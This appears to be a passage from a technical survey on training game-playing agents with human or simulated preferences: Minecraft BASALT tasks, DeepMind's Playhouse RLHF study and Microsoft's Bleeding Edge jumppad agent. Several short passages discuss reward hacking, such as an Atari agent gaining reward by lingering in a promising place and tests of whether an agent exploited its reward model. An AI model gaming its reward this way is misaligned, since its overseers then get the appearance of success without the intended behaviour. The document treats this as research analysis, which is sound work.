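In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues returned to the four tasks with an agent that uses neither a reward model nor comparisons. A video generator, fine-tuned on the recordings, predicts what a skilled player would see next. A second network learns from the agent's own play which actions produce those images. Ryu and colleagues measured how often their agent and several contest entries completed the tasks, instead of asking judges to compare videos.

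| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues' agent, no recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT fine-tuned by imitation | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

KAIROS, the entry trained partly on human comparisons, again did no better than imitation. BEDD lists eleven test worlds for each task, and the agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so a single world changes a result by 9 points. After only five hours of its own play, the new agent found caves nearly as often as people did. But no agent has completed a pen or a house in these tests with learned behavior, and GoUp used scripts for the ones it completed.

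In the house task, GoUp completed a house in 91% of attempts, close to the 100% for humans, but the 2022 judges had rated it 1.11, against 2.28 and 2.34 for the human players. The task also asked for the village's style and a suitable site, which a count of finished houses can miss.

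## Human raters and an imitation-trained agent in a simulated house

In a simulated house called the Playhouse, DeepMind researchers tested one agent both with and without training on human judgments, a comparison the BASALT contests never made. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues took an agent that imitated recorded players and fitted a reward model to marks that people had placed on videos of play. They trained the agent on the model's output and had people test it in live sessions. The Playhouse is a research simulation, not a commercial game, but people play it like one, steering an avatar through rooms full of toys, furniture and household objects and typing messages to each other.

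### The imitation agent

Each Playhouse session has two players. The setter thinks up a task or question, and the solver carries out the task or answers the question. Many setters received a general prompt, such as asking the other player to lift something, and filled in the details themselves. For an earlier paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the same team collected 275,676 five-minute episodes in which people played both roles, and about 34,000 more for testing. In total, the recordings contain 2.94 years of play.

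The agent learned through behavior cloning to move and speak like the human solvers. A second loss, which trained the network to recognize whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode, improved the agent's performance. When people played the setter in live sessions, they rated over 70% of interactions with the agent successful, which was about 75% of the success rate for human solvers.

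Players were idle for 69% of the recorded time on average. The imitation loss gives predicting an idle moment the same weight as predicting the grasp that decides whether a task succeeds. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) cites this equal weighting as a reason to add reinforcement learning, which can give more weight to the decisions that matter.

### What the raters marked

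Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's point of view and could skip back and forth. They clicked to mark a moment as positive if the solver had completed an instruction or come closer to doing so, and as negative if it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom both earned positive marks, while picking up another toy or knocking things over earned negative ones. Raters also marked each of the solver's chat messages as right or wrong.

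Some of the footage showed people playing with the imitation agent, and some showed two people playing together. In a third kind of session, a person watched the agent, took over its avatar when it failed, finished the task and handed control back, so the recording showed a mistake followed immediately by its correction.

The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Google DeepMind reports hundreds of participants in the whole project but doesn't say how many were raters. Most episodes had only one rater, so the marks rarely show where a second rater would have disagreed.

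### Comparing moments within one episode

Abramson and colleagues compared moments within a single episode. Asking raters which of two episodes was better would have worked poorly, because the episodes differed in their rooms, tasks and conversations. Even two long interactions that start identically soon diverge.

Their reward model gives a score $U_t$ to the episode up to time $t$. The later of two moments counts as better if all the marks between them are positive, and worse if all are negative. The team drops pairs with both kinds of mark in between and fits the scores to the remaining comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the Atari studies.

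Suppose the solver picks up the duck after 10 seconds, enters the bedroom after 20 and drops the duck after 30, and a rater marks these events as positive, positive and negative. Take the moments at 5, 15, 25 and 35 seconds. The later moment ranks higher in the pairs 5–15, 15–25 and 5–25, and the earlier one ranks higher in 25–35. The pairs 5–35 and 15–35 are discarded because they span both positive and negative marks. The three marks therefore produce four comparisons, and adding more moments would produce more. These comparisons are not independent, since one misplaced mark affects every pair that spans it. The number of marks therefore measures human effort better than the number of pairs.

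For pairs with no mark in between, a further loss penalizes any difference in score. This keeps the score flat until something happens.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in score:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

These rewards sum to the final score minus the initial score over an episode. If picking up the duck raises the score from 0 to 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 once, however long it then holds the duck. This should prevent one exploit from the Atari studies, in which an agent collected reward at every step by staying in a promising place. Dropping the duck and picking it up again should also earn nothing overall, if the drop lowers the score by as much as the second pickup raises it. The formula does not guarantee this, because the network has a memory of the episode and can score the second pickup differently.

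### Training the reward model and the agent

The reward model started as a copy of the imitation agent with an added output for the score. While it learned from the raters' marks, it continued to train on imitation and on matching images with instructions. For about a third of the episodes, the program also created an artificial example of bad behavior by swapping in an instruction or a solver's reply from another episode. These automatic labels were nearly always right, since a solver's actions seldom fit a randomly chosen instruction.

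The team also tried a model that predicted the raters' marks directly. Agents trained on its output did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than agents trained on the comparison-based scores.

Reinforcement learning needs far more play than people can supply live. The program therefore recreated the starting state of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer the agent's questions, so the agent can't learn much about conversation this way.

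The agent continued to learn by imitation throughout reinforcement learning. The team applied the imitation loss to half of each training batch, which came from recordings of people, and used the predicted reward to train on the other half, which came from the agent's own play. They also added a small KL penalty, but found it necessary only for the agent's decisions about when to speak.

### How people judged the result

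In live five-minute sessions, people rated 89% of interactions with the new agent successful. The paper reports this as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another, which implies a success rate of about 96% for human solvers. People rated the new agent significantly higher than the imitation agent, and it finished tasks sooner. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions. The 70% from 2021 is only a rough baseline, because it comes from an earlier round of testing with a somewhat smaller network.

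Live ratings are biased because people tend to give easier instructions to less competent agents, as the team describes in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). Here this would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

In a more controlled test, every agent faced the same 162 situations, taken from sessions in which setters had tried to find instructions the agent would struggle with. Each agent attempted each situation ten times, and people judged videos of the attempts. The agent trained on human marks again did significantly better than the imitation agent. It also outperformed an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

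Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six simple kinds of task, such as putting one object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly in the 162 situations. The agent trained on human marks improved on both. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the marks covered whatever people had asked for, not just six kinds of task. But much of the reason for using human judgment is that nobody could write a rule in advance for every request, and the setters' requests included making a triangle out of books and bringing "eatables" from the pantry.

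In the Playhouse, nobody defined what counts as "near" or as a row. The raters who marked the videos and the people who later tested the agent each used their own understanding, and the high ratings suggest that these agreed well enough for the reward model to pass them on to the agent. An experiment with simulated preferences, such as the console-game study by Jelley and colleagues, cannot test this agreement, because its rule already defines success. However, the Playhouse study did not train an agent on the same number of simulated marks, so it does not show how much human mistakes reduced the agent's performance.

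### Two rounds of feedback on building towers

For one task, the team repeated the cycle of feedback and training. People asked the imitation agent to build towers of various kinds, and raters marked the recordings. The team fitted a reward model to these marks and trained a new agent. People then gave the new agent similar requests, and the marks from both rounds went into a second reward model. Both reward models and both new agents started from the original imitation agent. Google DeepMind reports these success rates, as judged by people:

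| Player | Episodes of tower feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | None | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 55,000 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 121,000 | 72% |
| Human players | | 61% |

The second round added feedback on the improved agent's behavior and more than doubled the amount of feedback. The team did not train an agent with feedback on 121,000 episodes of the imitation agent's play, so the gain from 57% to 72% could come from feedback on the improved agent, the larger amount of feedback, or both.

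The human figure is an average that includes careless players. On an earlier set of test situations, average participants succeeded about 73% of the time, while experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 25 of them, the player had not tried to do the task. Another 41 were marked as failures because the rater made a mistake or applied a very strict standard, or because the case was ambiguous. The tower agent outperformed the average participant, but it may well not match an attentive one.

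### Whether the agent exploited the reward model

The predicted reward rose steadily during the main training run. It was about as high on tasks from held-out episodes, so the agent had not just memorized its training tasks. But the same reward model scored both sets, so exploiting it would have raised the predicted reward on both.

A scripted test gives better evidence. At intervals during training, a program checked whether the agent could put one named object next to another, and the result was not used in the agent's reward. The success rate rose to about twice that of the imitation agent. People also rated the finished agent higher than the imitation agent, so predicted reward and human ratings both rose overall. But people did not rate versions from different points in training, so the study would have missed a peak in human ratings followed by a small decline.

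The reward model was frozen during this run, yet the agent showed none of the collapse seen in three Atari games. The continued imitation, the reward for changes in score, the footage of skilled human play or the large number of marks may have prevented it. The study did not remove these one at a time, so the cause is unclear.

Abramson and colleagues still describe their reward models as "local", meaning that the scores are useful only for behavior close to the current agent's. A later test in the same house suggests that unfamiliar tasks are a bigger problem than unfamiliar agents. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, evaluated a network trained on about 547,000 episodes to predict whether people would judge a task successful. Its accuracy was 85.4% for new agents on familiar tasks, close to the human level of about 88%, but 49.9% on new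 tasks, where guessing would give 50%. A large pretrained vision-language model, fine-tuned on the same labels, reached 59.3% on the new tasks. None of these agents had trained on the network's output, so the test gives little evidence about how accurate the network would be if an agent learned to exploit its errors.

The marks may also make an agent short-sighted. Raters judge what they have just seen, and every mark counts equally. Suppose an agent can reach a book only by taking apart a pile of other objects. If raters have often marked knocking things over as a mistake, the agent may avoid touching the pile and so fail the task. Abramson and colleagues suggest collecting judgments over longer stretches, but each judgment would then cover more play, and raters would make fewer of them.

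### What the scale means for a small studio

The marked episodes contain about 30,000 hours of footage. Even if raters skimmed each five-minute episode in one minute, marking them all once would take around 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. People also had to play the sessions in real time. Google DeepMind says the whole project recorded more than 25 years of interaction, which is more than a small studio could collect.

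A studio might not need that much. The agent in the main experiment had to handle almost any request in a house full of objects, and the experiment did not vary the number of marks, so it does not show how few would be enough. But the tower task was much narrower and still used 55,000 episodes in its first round, or about 4,600 hours if they too lasted five minutes. A studio could adopt the marking more easily than the rest of the method. Raters can mark ordinary recordings of test play, without the game being restarted from matching positions, and can make several judgments in each viewing.

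For a new skill, demonstrations may take less human effort than marks. In the 2021 paper, the imitation agent learned to clear objects off a surface from about one hour of human demonstrations, and to handle a new object, a drum, from less than 12 hours. Both results depended on the agent's earlier training on years of recorded play.

Google DeepMind's later work relies less on human judgments for training. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the company's SIMA Team, describes an agent trained in the Playhouse and in commercial games such as *Valheim* and *No Man's Sky*. After learning by imitation, the agent trains on tasks whose results a program can check. In one experiment, a Gemini model both generates the tasks and scores the attempts. The team uses people's success ratings and side-by-side comparisons to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. Because raters disagree, it collects five ratings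 for each video.

In the commercial games, the checking programs mostly have to read text off the screen because the games do not expose their internal state. A studio working on its own game can read that state directly, so it could write such checks more easily than DeepMind did and save its raters' time for qualities that no check covers, such as style.

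## The console-game agent: pretraining and the reward model

The Playhouse agent learned from millions of human marks in a research simulation. Jelley and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained theirs in a commercial console game, with a much narrower goal and only simulated preferences. Because a rule defined success exactly, they could measure the contribution of each stage of their training procedure, which they had borrowed from language models.

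### The game and the task

*Bleeding Edge*, released for the Xbox One in 2020, is an online game for two teams of four. Each player controls one of thirteen characters and sees the game through a third-person camera that they can turn. The camera shows only part of the surroundings, so a single image rarely shows the whole situation.

The experiments cover only the start of a match on the map Skygarden. Players appear at one of four nearby points on their team's launch island and run to one of three jumppads, yellow ramps that throw them across to the main island. Each jumppad leads to a different area, so the best choice in a real match depends on where the opponents are. The researchers wanted an agent that always ran to the same jumppad, the left one in some experiments and the right one in others. An ideal run takes about ten seconds.

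The agent receives the screen image ten times a second, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with no map or coordinates. It responds with settings for a complete controller, which has 12 buttons and two joysticks. The program splits each joystick into a horizontal and a vertical direction with 11 positions each, so the network makes 16 choices at every step. If each button is either pressed or not, that allows $2^{12} \times 11^4$ combinations, or about 60 million. An agent that chooses at random rarely leaves the starting area, and its success rate is 0%.

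A programmer with access to the agent's position could write a reward for this task, for instance by giving the agent points for each step toward the left jumppad. Jelley and colleagues did not use such information because they wanted a method that would also work in other games and for goals that are hard to put into a formula, such as a style of play. They chose the jumppad task as a stand-in for those goals because a program can check which jumppad the agent reached.

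### Pretraining on two years of matches

The game's servers had saved ordinary matches as replay files, which contain the game's internal state and every player's controller inputs. The researchers therefore did not have to infer the actions from video, as OpenAI had to for VPT. Players had agreed to the recording when they accepted the license terms at their first login, and the researchers removed the Xbox user IDs.

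The training set contained 71,940 recordings of individual players from 8,788 matches played between September 2020 and October 2022. The recordings total 9,875 hours, averaging about eight minutes each, so the opening run to a jumppad makes up only about 2% of a typical recording. The researchers did not select players by skill and removed only the moments when a player did nothing.

The policy has 103 million parameters. One part converts each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. The other part is a transformer, the type of network used in chat assistants, which reads the latest 32 lists and predicts the player's 16 controller choices. Its memory therefore goes back about three seconds. A longer memory would give the agent more information about its surroundings but slow down every decision. Training for roughly one pass through the recordings took about four days on eight graphics processors.

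The researchers then ran the agent 1,000 times from random starting points. It reached a jumppad in 56% of runs and favored the middle one, as human players do.

The trouble came partly from differences between the test and the recordings. The recordings show all thirteen characters, many with customized looks, but the test used only the default version of a character called Ninja. The agent also began each test run with an empty memory, whereas a recorded player's run to the jumppad follows an opening animation or earlier play. Small errors then add up, because each wrong step leads to images less like those in the recordings. Tot, Ishida and colleagues faced the same kind of mismatch in *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game*, when they trained agents to follow a given path in *Bleeding Edge*.

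The agent also copied the recorded players' poor play, and a larger network and more recordings would not fix this. Jelley, Cao and colleagues explain on a web page about the project, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, that scaling up gives an agent more knowledge of the game but no way to tell expert behavior from novice behavior.

Some agents may also have failed because they ran out of time rather than because they were lost. In later stages, an episode lasted at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the same limit applied here, an agent that made a detour had little chance of finishing.

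### Fine-tuning on 300 runs

For the next stage, the researchers picked 300 successful runs from the recordings, 100 for each jumppad. All used Ninja, and each ended when the player reached the jumppad. At ten seconds each, the runs total about 50 minutes of play. Further imitation training on them took less than an hour on four graphics processors.

| Agent | Imitation data | Runs that reached any jumppad |
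|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 0% |
| Pretrained only | 9,875 hours of general play | 56% |
| Trained from scratch on the selected runs | 300 runs | About 80% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Both | 89% |

The fine-tuned agent also divided its runs more evenly among the three jumppads, as expected from the balanced selection. It is less clear how much its skill improved. The selected runs contained no wandering, but they also matched the test by using Ninja and covering only the launch island. The study did not separate how much each of these effects contributed to the rise from 56% to 89%.

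Pretraining cut the failure rate roughly in half (last two rows of the table). With 1,000 runs per agent, the nine-point gap is too large to come from luck in individual runs. However, Jelley and colleagues describe only one agent of this size trained from scratch, and another training run might have given a different result. The smaller networks they trained from scratch, with 4 million and 25 million parameters, failed more often.

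Without pretraining, the agent also chose among the jumppads much less evenly. Although a third of its training examples went to the left jumppad, fewer than 10% of its runs reached it, compared with over 30% for the pretrained and fine-tuned agent. Because the agent trained from scratch so rarely shows the desired behavior, collecting enough useful comparisons from a judge would take much longer.

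Pretraining also helped the agent recover from mistakes. Jelley and colleagues saw fine-tuned agents miss a jumppad, hit the wall behind it, turn around and come back. None of the 300 selected runs includes such a recovery, so the agent must have learned it from the general recordings. Agents trained only on the selected runs kept running into the wall, since moving forward was the most common action in their data. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal and don't report how often agents recovered.

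Fine-tuning made the agent more reliable, but its routes were less varied than the pretrained agent's. Of the fine-tuned agent's runs that reached the right-hand jumppad, 84% began at one starting point at the bottom left of the island, and only 1% began at the starting points on the right. This loss of variety affected one of the reward models and, as the next section describes, made it harder to train the agent to go right.

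An agent might also be trained to go left without comparisons, by fine-tuning it only on the 100 selected runs to the left jumppad. Jelley and colleagues argue that, in general, there may not be enough clean demonstrations of a desired behavior for robust imitation, which is plausible for an unusual playing style. But in this task the 100 demonstrations were already available, and the study includes no agent fine-tuned on them alone, so it does not show that this goal required a reward model.

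### A rule in place of a judge

The researchers ran the fine-tuned agent 2,400 times to produce material for comparison. They used 1,000 of the runs to train reward models and kept 1,400 for testing. A simple rule supplied the preferences:

1. A run to the chosen jumppad beats a run to another jumppad.
2. A run to another jumppad beats a run that reaches none.
3. Between two runs with the same outcome, the shorter one wins.

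If the left jumppad is the goal, a left run of 9.0 seconds beats a left run of 9.5 seconds, and both beat a run to the middle that took only 8 seconds. The rule ranks the runs from best to worst, apart from ties in length, so the program can compare every pair and get up to $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons from $M$ runs. The full training set of 1,000 runs gives 499,500, which the paper rounds to 500,000. For smaller experiments the researchers used all the pairs within a smaller group of runs, so 100 comparisons involve only about 15 runs.

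Jelley and colleagues used simulated preferences so they could study how the number of comparisons affects the reward model without the mistakes and disagreements of human judges. They estimate that a person would need less than an hour to make 100 comparisons for this task. Watching two ten-second runs for each comparison would take 33 minutes. The estimate does not address the quality of the answers. A person may well misjudge which of two similar runs was half a second faster, or may not care about the difference. The researchers acknowledge that most games will require feedback from a human designer, which may add errors to the labels.

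### A reward model built on the agent's features

Reward models for language models tend to do better when they are built from the network that generates the answers than when they are trained from scratch, presumably because that network already represents differences that matter for judging answers. Jelley and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a game agent.

Their reward model scores a run in three steps.

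1. The program feeds the run's images into the fine-tuned agent. Instead of the controller choices, it takes the 1,024 numbers that the transformer outputs at each step. These numbers, called features, summarize the latest 32 images.
2. A small network reduces the features of each step to three numbers. With 100 steps, this gives 300 numbers.
3. Another small network converts the 300 numbers into a single score for the run.

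Only the two small networks learn from the comparisons, and the agent's own weights stay frozen. Based on the layer sizes, the two networks together have about 340,000 weights, 0.3% as many as the agent, which helps explain why they could learn from so few comparisons. The last network receives the steps in order, so the score can depend on how the run ended.

As a control, the researchers built a reward model on random features. They multiplied the pixels of each image by fixed random weights to get 512 numbers, which contained no information about earlier images. The networks trained on the comparisons had the same form as before.

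With the agent's features, the reward model predicted the rule's choice for over 90% of test pairs after about 100 comparisons, and for nearly 100% after 500,000. It did better than the model with random features at every number of comparisons.

To reach 90% accuracy, the reward model must have learned to compare the lengths of runs as well as their outcomes, because the rule ranks runs by both. Suppose that 30% of runs reach the left jumppad, 59% reach another and 11% reach none, which is close to the fine-tuned agent's behavior. In about 45% of random pairs, both runs would have the same outcome, so the rule would rank them by length alone. A model that recognized every outcome but ranked these pairs at random would be right about 77% of the time.

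Length may have been easy to learn because the program padded every run shorter than 100 steps with black images, so a network could infer a run's length from where the black images began. The overall accuracy also doesn't show which pairs the model got wrong. Confusing two left runs that differ by a fifth of a second would do little harm, but preferring a run to the wrong jumppad could teach the agent the wrong behavior.

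The test runs came from the same fine-tuned agent as the training runs, so the accuracy applies only to that agent's behavior. Tien and colleagues' robots had failed despite similarly accurate reward models, but these reward models were good enough to train an agent that reliably reached the left jumppad.

### The random-feature model that got worse with more data

The random-feature model generally improved with more comparisons when the left jumppad was the goal, though its results varied widely. When the goal was the right jumppad, it got worse, and its accuracy fell to about 20% with the larger numbers of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

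Jelley and colleagues call this trend surprising and suggest a cause. Most of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right began at the bottom-left starting point. The reward model may have learned to give high scores to short runs from that point instead of to runs that reached the right jumppad. The agent's features, which carry more information about what happens during a run, would make these two kinds of run easier to tell apart.

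This shortcut is plausible, but it does not explain why accuracy fell so far. The test runs came from the same agent, so the shortcut should have worked on them too. If 84% of the successful runs in both sets start at the bottom left, a model that favors this starting point should usually rank a successful run above an unsuccessful one and score above 50%. A model that had only memorized its training pairs should score near 50%. An accuracy of 20% means that the model ranked 80% of the test pairs the wrong way round. A fault in the labels or the code could cause this, but Jelley and colleagues do not discuss one.

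Random features are a weak baseline, even leaving aside the result for the right jumppad. They cover one image, while the agent's features cover 32, there are half as many of them, and they are untrained. The study shows that the agent's features are useful for predicting the rule's preferences. It does not show how many comparisons they save over training from scratch, because it did not test a reward model that learned its own features from the images, as the Atari reward models did. The researchers also did not compare features from the fine-tuned agent with features from an agent trained without the 9,875 hours of general play, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from pretraining.

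### Why reusing the agent's network worked here but not on Atari

In their 2018 Atari study, Ibarz and colleagues had already tried to reuse parts of the agent in the reward model. According to an appendix to their paper, training became unstable when the two networks shared weights or when they copied weights from one network to the other.

Sharing weights probably caused problems because training each network disturbed the other. Every correction to the reward model also changed the features the agent used to make decisions, and every change to the agent altered the predicted rewards. This could not happen in *Bleeding Edge* because the reward model used a frozen copy of the agent's network and was fully trained before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then changed only the agent's last layers.

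This doesn't explain why copying also caused trouble, since copied weights can train separately afterwards. The amount of pretraining is a better explanation. The *Bleeding Edge* agent had at least 7,000 times as much recorded play to learn from as any Atari agent. Most of the Atari agents played badly after imitation alone, so their networks may have learned little worth copying.

The Playhouse study's reward model, also copied from an imitation agent, worked well without frozen weights, so freezing the features is not essential. Both successful studies had extensive pretraining and kept the reward model fixed during reinforcement learning, whereas the Atari agents had little pretraining and a reward model that kept changing. The evidence does not show which of these differences mattered more. Repeating the *Bleeding Edge* experiment with a smaller share of the recordings would test how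 much pretraining matters, and it would take little extra labeling effort because a rule supplies the labels.

Atari was also harder for the reward model, which had to assign reward to the right moments over a long game. Small timing errors could mislead the agent. In *Bleeding Edge*, the reward model gave a single score to each run of at most ten seconds, so it could not misplace reward within a run.

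Frozen features contain what the network needed to predict players' actions, but they may lack other information. This task would not expose that drawback, because the jumppad rule depends almost entirely on where the agent is and where it is heading, and an agent has to track both to imitate players. If a designer cared about something that hardly affects the next button press, such as whether a character's movements look natural to a spectator, the features might not contain enough information, in which case more comparisons would not help. The designer could then unfreeze part of the network, but training it might take more comparisons.

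### From experiment to position paper

Jelley and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025, adding Amos Storkey as an author. The June 2024 version investigated how the training procedure for language models could be applied to a game agent. In the revised version, which they call a position paper, they argue that researchers should train agents this way to make them more general, robust and aligned, and they present the game experiment as a proof of concept.

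The revised abstract gives no success rates or accuracies. The figures for the *Bleeding Edge* agent come from the 2024 version, and Jelley and colleagues reported the same results for pretraining and the reward model in a workshop paper that year.

The revised paper contrasts its approach with two others. Conventional reinforcement learning needs a carefully designed reward and is difficult to scale up to agents that can handle new tasks. The other approach uses a language model as the agent, but the paper argues that language models, despite their general abilities, struggle to act in complex environments. It proposes applying their training procedure to a network that learns directly from images and controller inputs.

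The experiment supports some parts of this position better than others. The lower failure rate after pretraining and the recoveries from the wall are modest evidence of robustness. Generality is largely untested, because the agent was fine-tuned and evaluated with one character, on one map, in a task of about ten seconds. Alignment with a designer's wishes is also untested, because the preferences came from a rule.

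The position also depends on a large supply of recorded play. Microsoft had 9,875 hours from *Bleeding Edge* because the game had been running online for more than two years, but a studio usually wants its agents before release, when few recordings exist. Jelley and colleagues suggest starting from a model pretrained on similar games, which is feasible in their setup because screen images and controller inputs have the same form in every game. Training sets covering many games already exist, such as NitroGen's. But the *Bleeding Edge* experiment used only features learned from that game, so it did not test whether features learned from other games would also let a reward model learn from about 100 comparisons.

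## The console-game agent: reinforcement learning toward one behavior

Jelley and colleagues then used the reward model to train the fine-tuned *Bleeding Edge* agent to run to one chosen jumppad. All the preferences used for these results were simulated. Training worked for the left jumppad but at first largely failed for the right one, although the two tasks look equally hard.

### One score for a whole run

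In this stage the agent made the run to the jumppads over and over from random starting points. After each attempt, the frozen reward model gave the whole run a single score $\hat r(\tau)$, normalized so that the runs in its training data span 0 to 1. The agent learned from these scores through REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 whose loss for one run is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\hat r(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots)$$

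This is the imitation loss from the first section, summed over the run and multiplied by the score. In effect, the agent imitates its own play, strongly if the run scored 0.9 and hardly at all if it scored 0.1. Almost every run makes the actions in it more probable. But the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so over many runs the actions from high-scoring runs become more probable and the others less.

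REINFORCE gives every step in a run the same weight, whether or not it contributed to the score. Only averaging over many runs corrects for a wrong turn in an otherwise good one. PPO, the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, estimates how much better each action was than the average one and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Jelley and colleagues chose REINFORCE because language-model researchers had found PPO needlessly complex when the reward arrives only at the end. In that research, the limit on policy changes also rarely took effect, since the starting policy was already close to the final one.

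The program updated the agent after every 16 runs, so 9,600 runs gave 600 updates. Each run lasted ten seconds or less, for a total of at most 27 hours of play. Each training run occupied one machine for about a day.

This stage changed only the small network after the transformer. Its layer sizes imply about 1.1 million weights, roughly 1% of the agent's 103 million. The researchers froze the rest to preserve what the agent had learned in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could change how the agent acted in a situation but not how its network represented it.

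### Training toward the left jumppad

The fine-tuned agent already reached the left jumppad in over 30% of its runs, so a batch of 16 runs contained about five examples to reinforce. Jelley and colleagues trained agents with reward models built on 100 to 500,000 comparisons. Every reward model was good enough to make the agent reach the left jumppad consistently, and more comparisons generally gave better results.

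The success with 100 comparisons is the most informative result, because that reward model still misranked nearly one in ten test pairs. A wrong score on one run probably does little harm when the other runs in the batch outweigh it. Errors that all favored the same wrong behavior would do more harm.

The agents needed most of the 600 updates to learn the task. To speed this up, Jelley and colleagues added preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They used the reward model to score the runs that supplied the comparisons, kept the 20% with the highest predicted reward and trained the agent to imitate them. In the formula above, these runs get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. This stage required no new play and took less than an hour on four graphics processors. It resembles Reinforced Self-Training, a 2023 method for language models, but that method can repeat the cycle of generating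 and imitating several times, whereas they completed it only once.

With all 1,000 runs, the agent imitates the best fifth, or 200. More than 300 of the 1,000 should have reached the left jumppad, so an accurate reward model would select only left runs, and mostly fast ones. The reward model trained on 100 comparisons used only about 15 runs, so the agent had three to imitate. Preference fine-tuning improved later training with every reward model, so even three well-chosen runs seem to have helped.

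After preference fine-tuning alone, the agent favored the chosen jumppad but did not reach it reliably. Reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons then raised its success rate to nearly 100%.

### Why the right jumppad was harder

Without preference fine-tuning, agents trained to go right succeeded in only about 40% of runs after a day of training. Jelley and colleagues traced the problem to the fine-tuned agent's behavior. Its runs to the left jumppad were spread fairly evenly across all four starting points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right jumppad began at the two points on the right-hand side of the island. The agent almost never did what the reward model would reward when it started from those two points.

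To see how rare the behavior was, suppose that 30% of the fine-tuned agent's runs reach the left jumppad and 30% the right one, roughly an even three-way split of its 89% success rate. The last column of the table shows how many times the agent would succeed in a full day of training if its behavior did not change.

| Goal and starting side | Share of runs that reach the goal | Successes in 4,800 runs from that side |
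|---|---|---|
| Left jumppad, from either side | 30% | 1,440 |
| Right jumppad, from the left-hand side | 59% | 2,850 |
| Right jumppad, from the right-hand side | 0.6% | 29 |

Twenty-nine successes in 600 updates is about one every 20 updates. The runs in between also affect training, because the simulated preferences rank a run to the wrong jumppad above a run that reaches none. An agent starting on the right therefore gets a moderate score for running to the left or middle jumppad, and REINFORCE makes that behavior more likely.

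In a simplified case with only two possible outcomes, the average update toward the better one is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent produces it. This product is 0.21 when $p$ is 30% and about 0.006 when $p$ is 0.6%, which makes the update about 35 times smaller. Learning speeds up once the behavior becomes common, but a day of training may end before that happens.

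The final figure of 40% fits this account. Half of the runs start on the right-hand side, so an agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would score 50%. A breakdown of the trained agent's success by starting point would have confirmed the explanation directly, but the study doesn't give one.

Preference fine-tuning solved the problem, and the agent then learned to go right almost every time within the same 600 updates. If the 200 imitated runs had the same mix of starting points as the agent's other successful runs to the right, only about two of them began on the right-hand side. The agent must have carried over something from the runs that began on the left, perhaps a tendency to steer toward the right jumppad once it comes into view.

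### A missing behavior or a faulty reward?

A success rate that stays low could also mean that the agent is exploiting its reward model, and that problem needs a different remedy. An agent that never produces the desired behavior needs demonstrations or more varied play, and a better reward model won't help. But if the reward model gives some other behavior a higher score, more play makes the problem worse, and the experimenter has to collect new comparisons.

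Even a plot of predicted reward might not distinguish the two. If an agent that starts on the right and runs to the wrong jumppad learned to get there faster, its predicted reward would rise while its success rate stayed flat, which would look like overoptimization. But the higher reward would be correct, because the rule behind the preferences also favors shorter runs, while the success rate measures only the first part of that rule.

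One way to tell is to check how the reward model scores runs from the right-hand side to the right jumppad. Its high overall accuracy is not enough to tell, because by the estimate above, the 1,400 test runs include only about four such runs, which appear in fewer than 1% of the test pairs. A reward model could misjudge all of those pairs and still have an accuracy above 99%.

The agent that was first fine-tuned on preferences provides better evidence. After further training with the same kind of reward model, it reached the right jumppad in nearly all its runs, including those that began on the right. If the reward model had preferred other behavior from those starting points, reinforcement learning would have pulled the agent away from the goal. The original agent therefore almost certainly failed because there were too few examples to reward.

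### Does fine-tuning make the agent too narrow?

Jelley and colleagues blamed the lack of examples on fine-tuning, which had made the agent more reliable but less varied. To test this, they applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained agent without first fine-tuning it on the 300 selected runs. They used the same reward models, fitted to the fine-tuned agent's runs.

The pretrained agent's results for the two jumppads were more even without fine-tuning, although the left one still had a slight advantage. The agent learned much more slowly than the fine-tuned one, and its success was lower at the start and at the end. The researchers regard the more even results as confirmation of their explanation. However, the gap would also have narrowed if success on the left had fallen and success on the right had stayed the same, and the researchers do not claim that the pretrained agent ended up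 going right more often than the fine-tuned one. The test suggests that fine-tuning caused much of the imbalance, but it doesn't show that skipping fine-tuning gives a better agent.

In another experiment, agents trained from scratch on the 300 selected runs went through the same process, with reward models fitted to 500,000 comparisons of their own play. The pretrained and fine-tuned agent did significantly better than a from-scratch agent of equal size when the goal was the left jumppad, but worse when it was the right one. The researchers again attribute the poor result on the right to a lack of variety, but by their own measure the from-scratch agent was less varied, since it reached the left jumppad in under 10% of runs. Results also differed widely between training runs, and an intermediate-sized agent happened to favor the right jumppad from the beginning.

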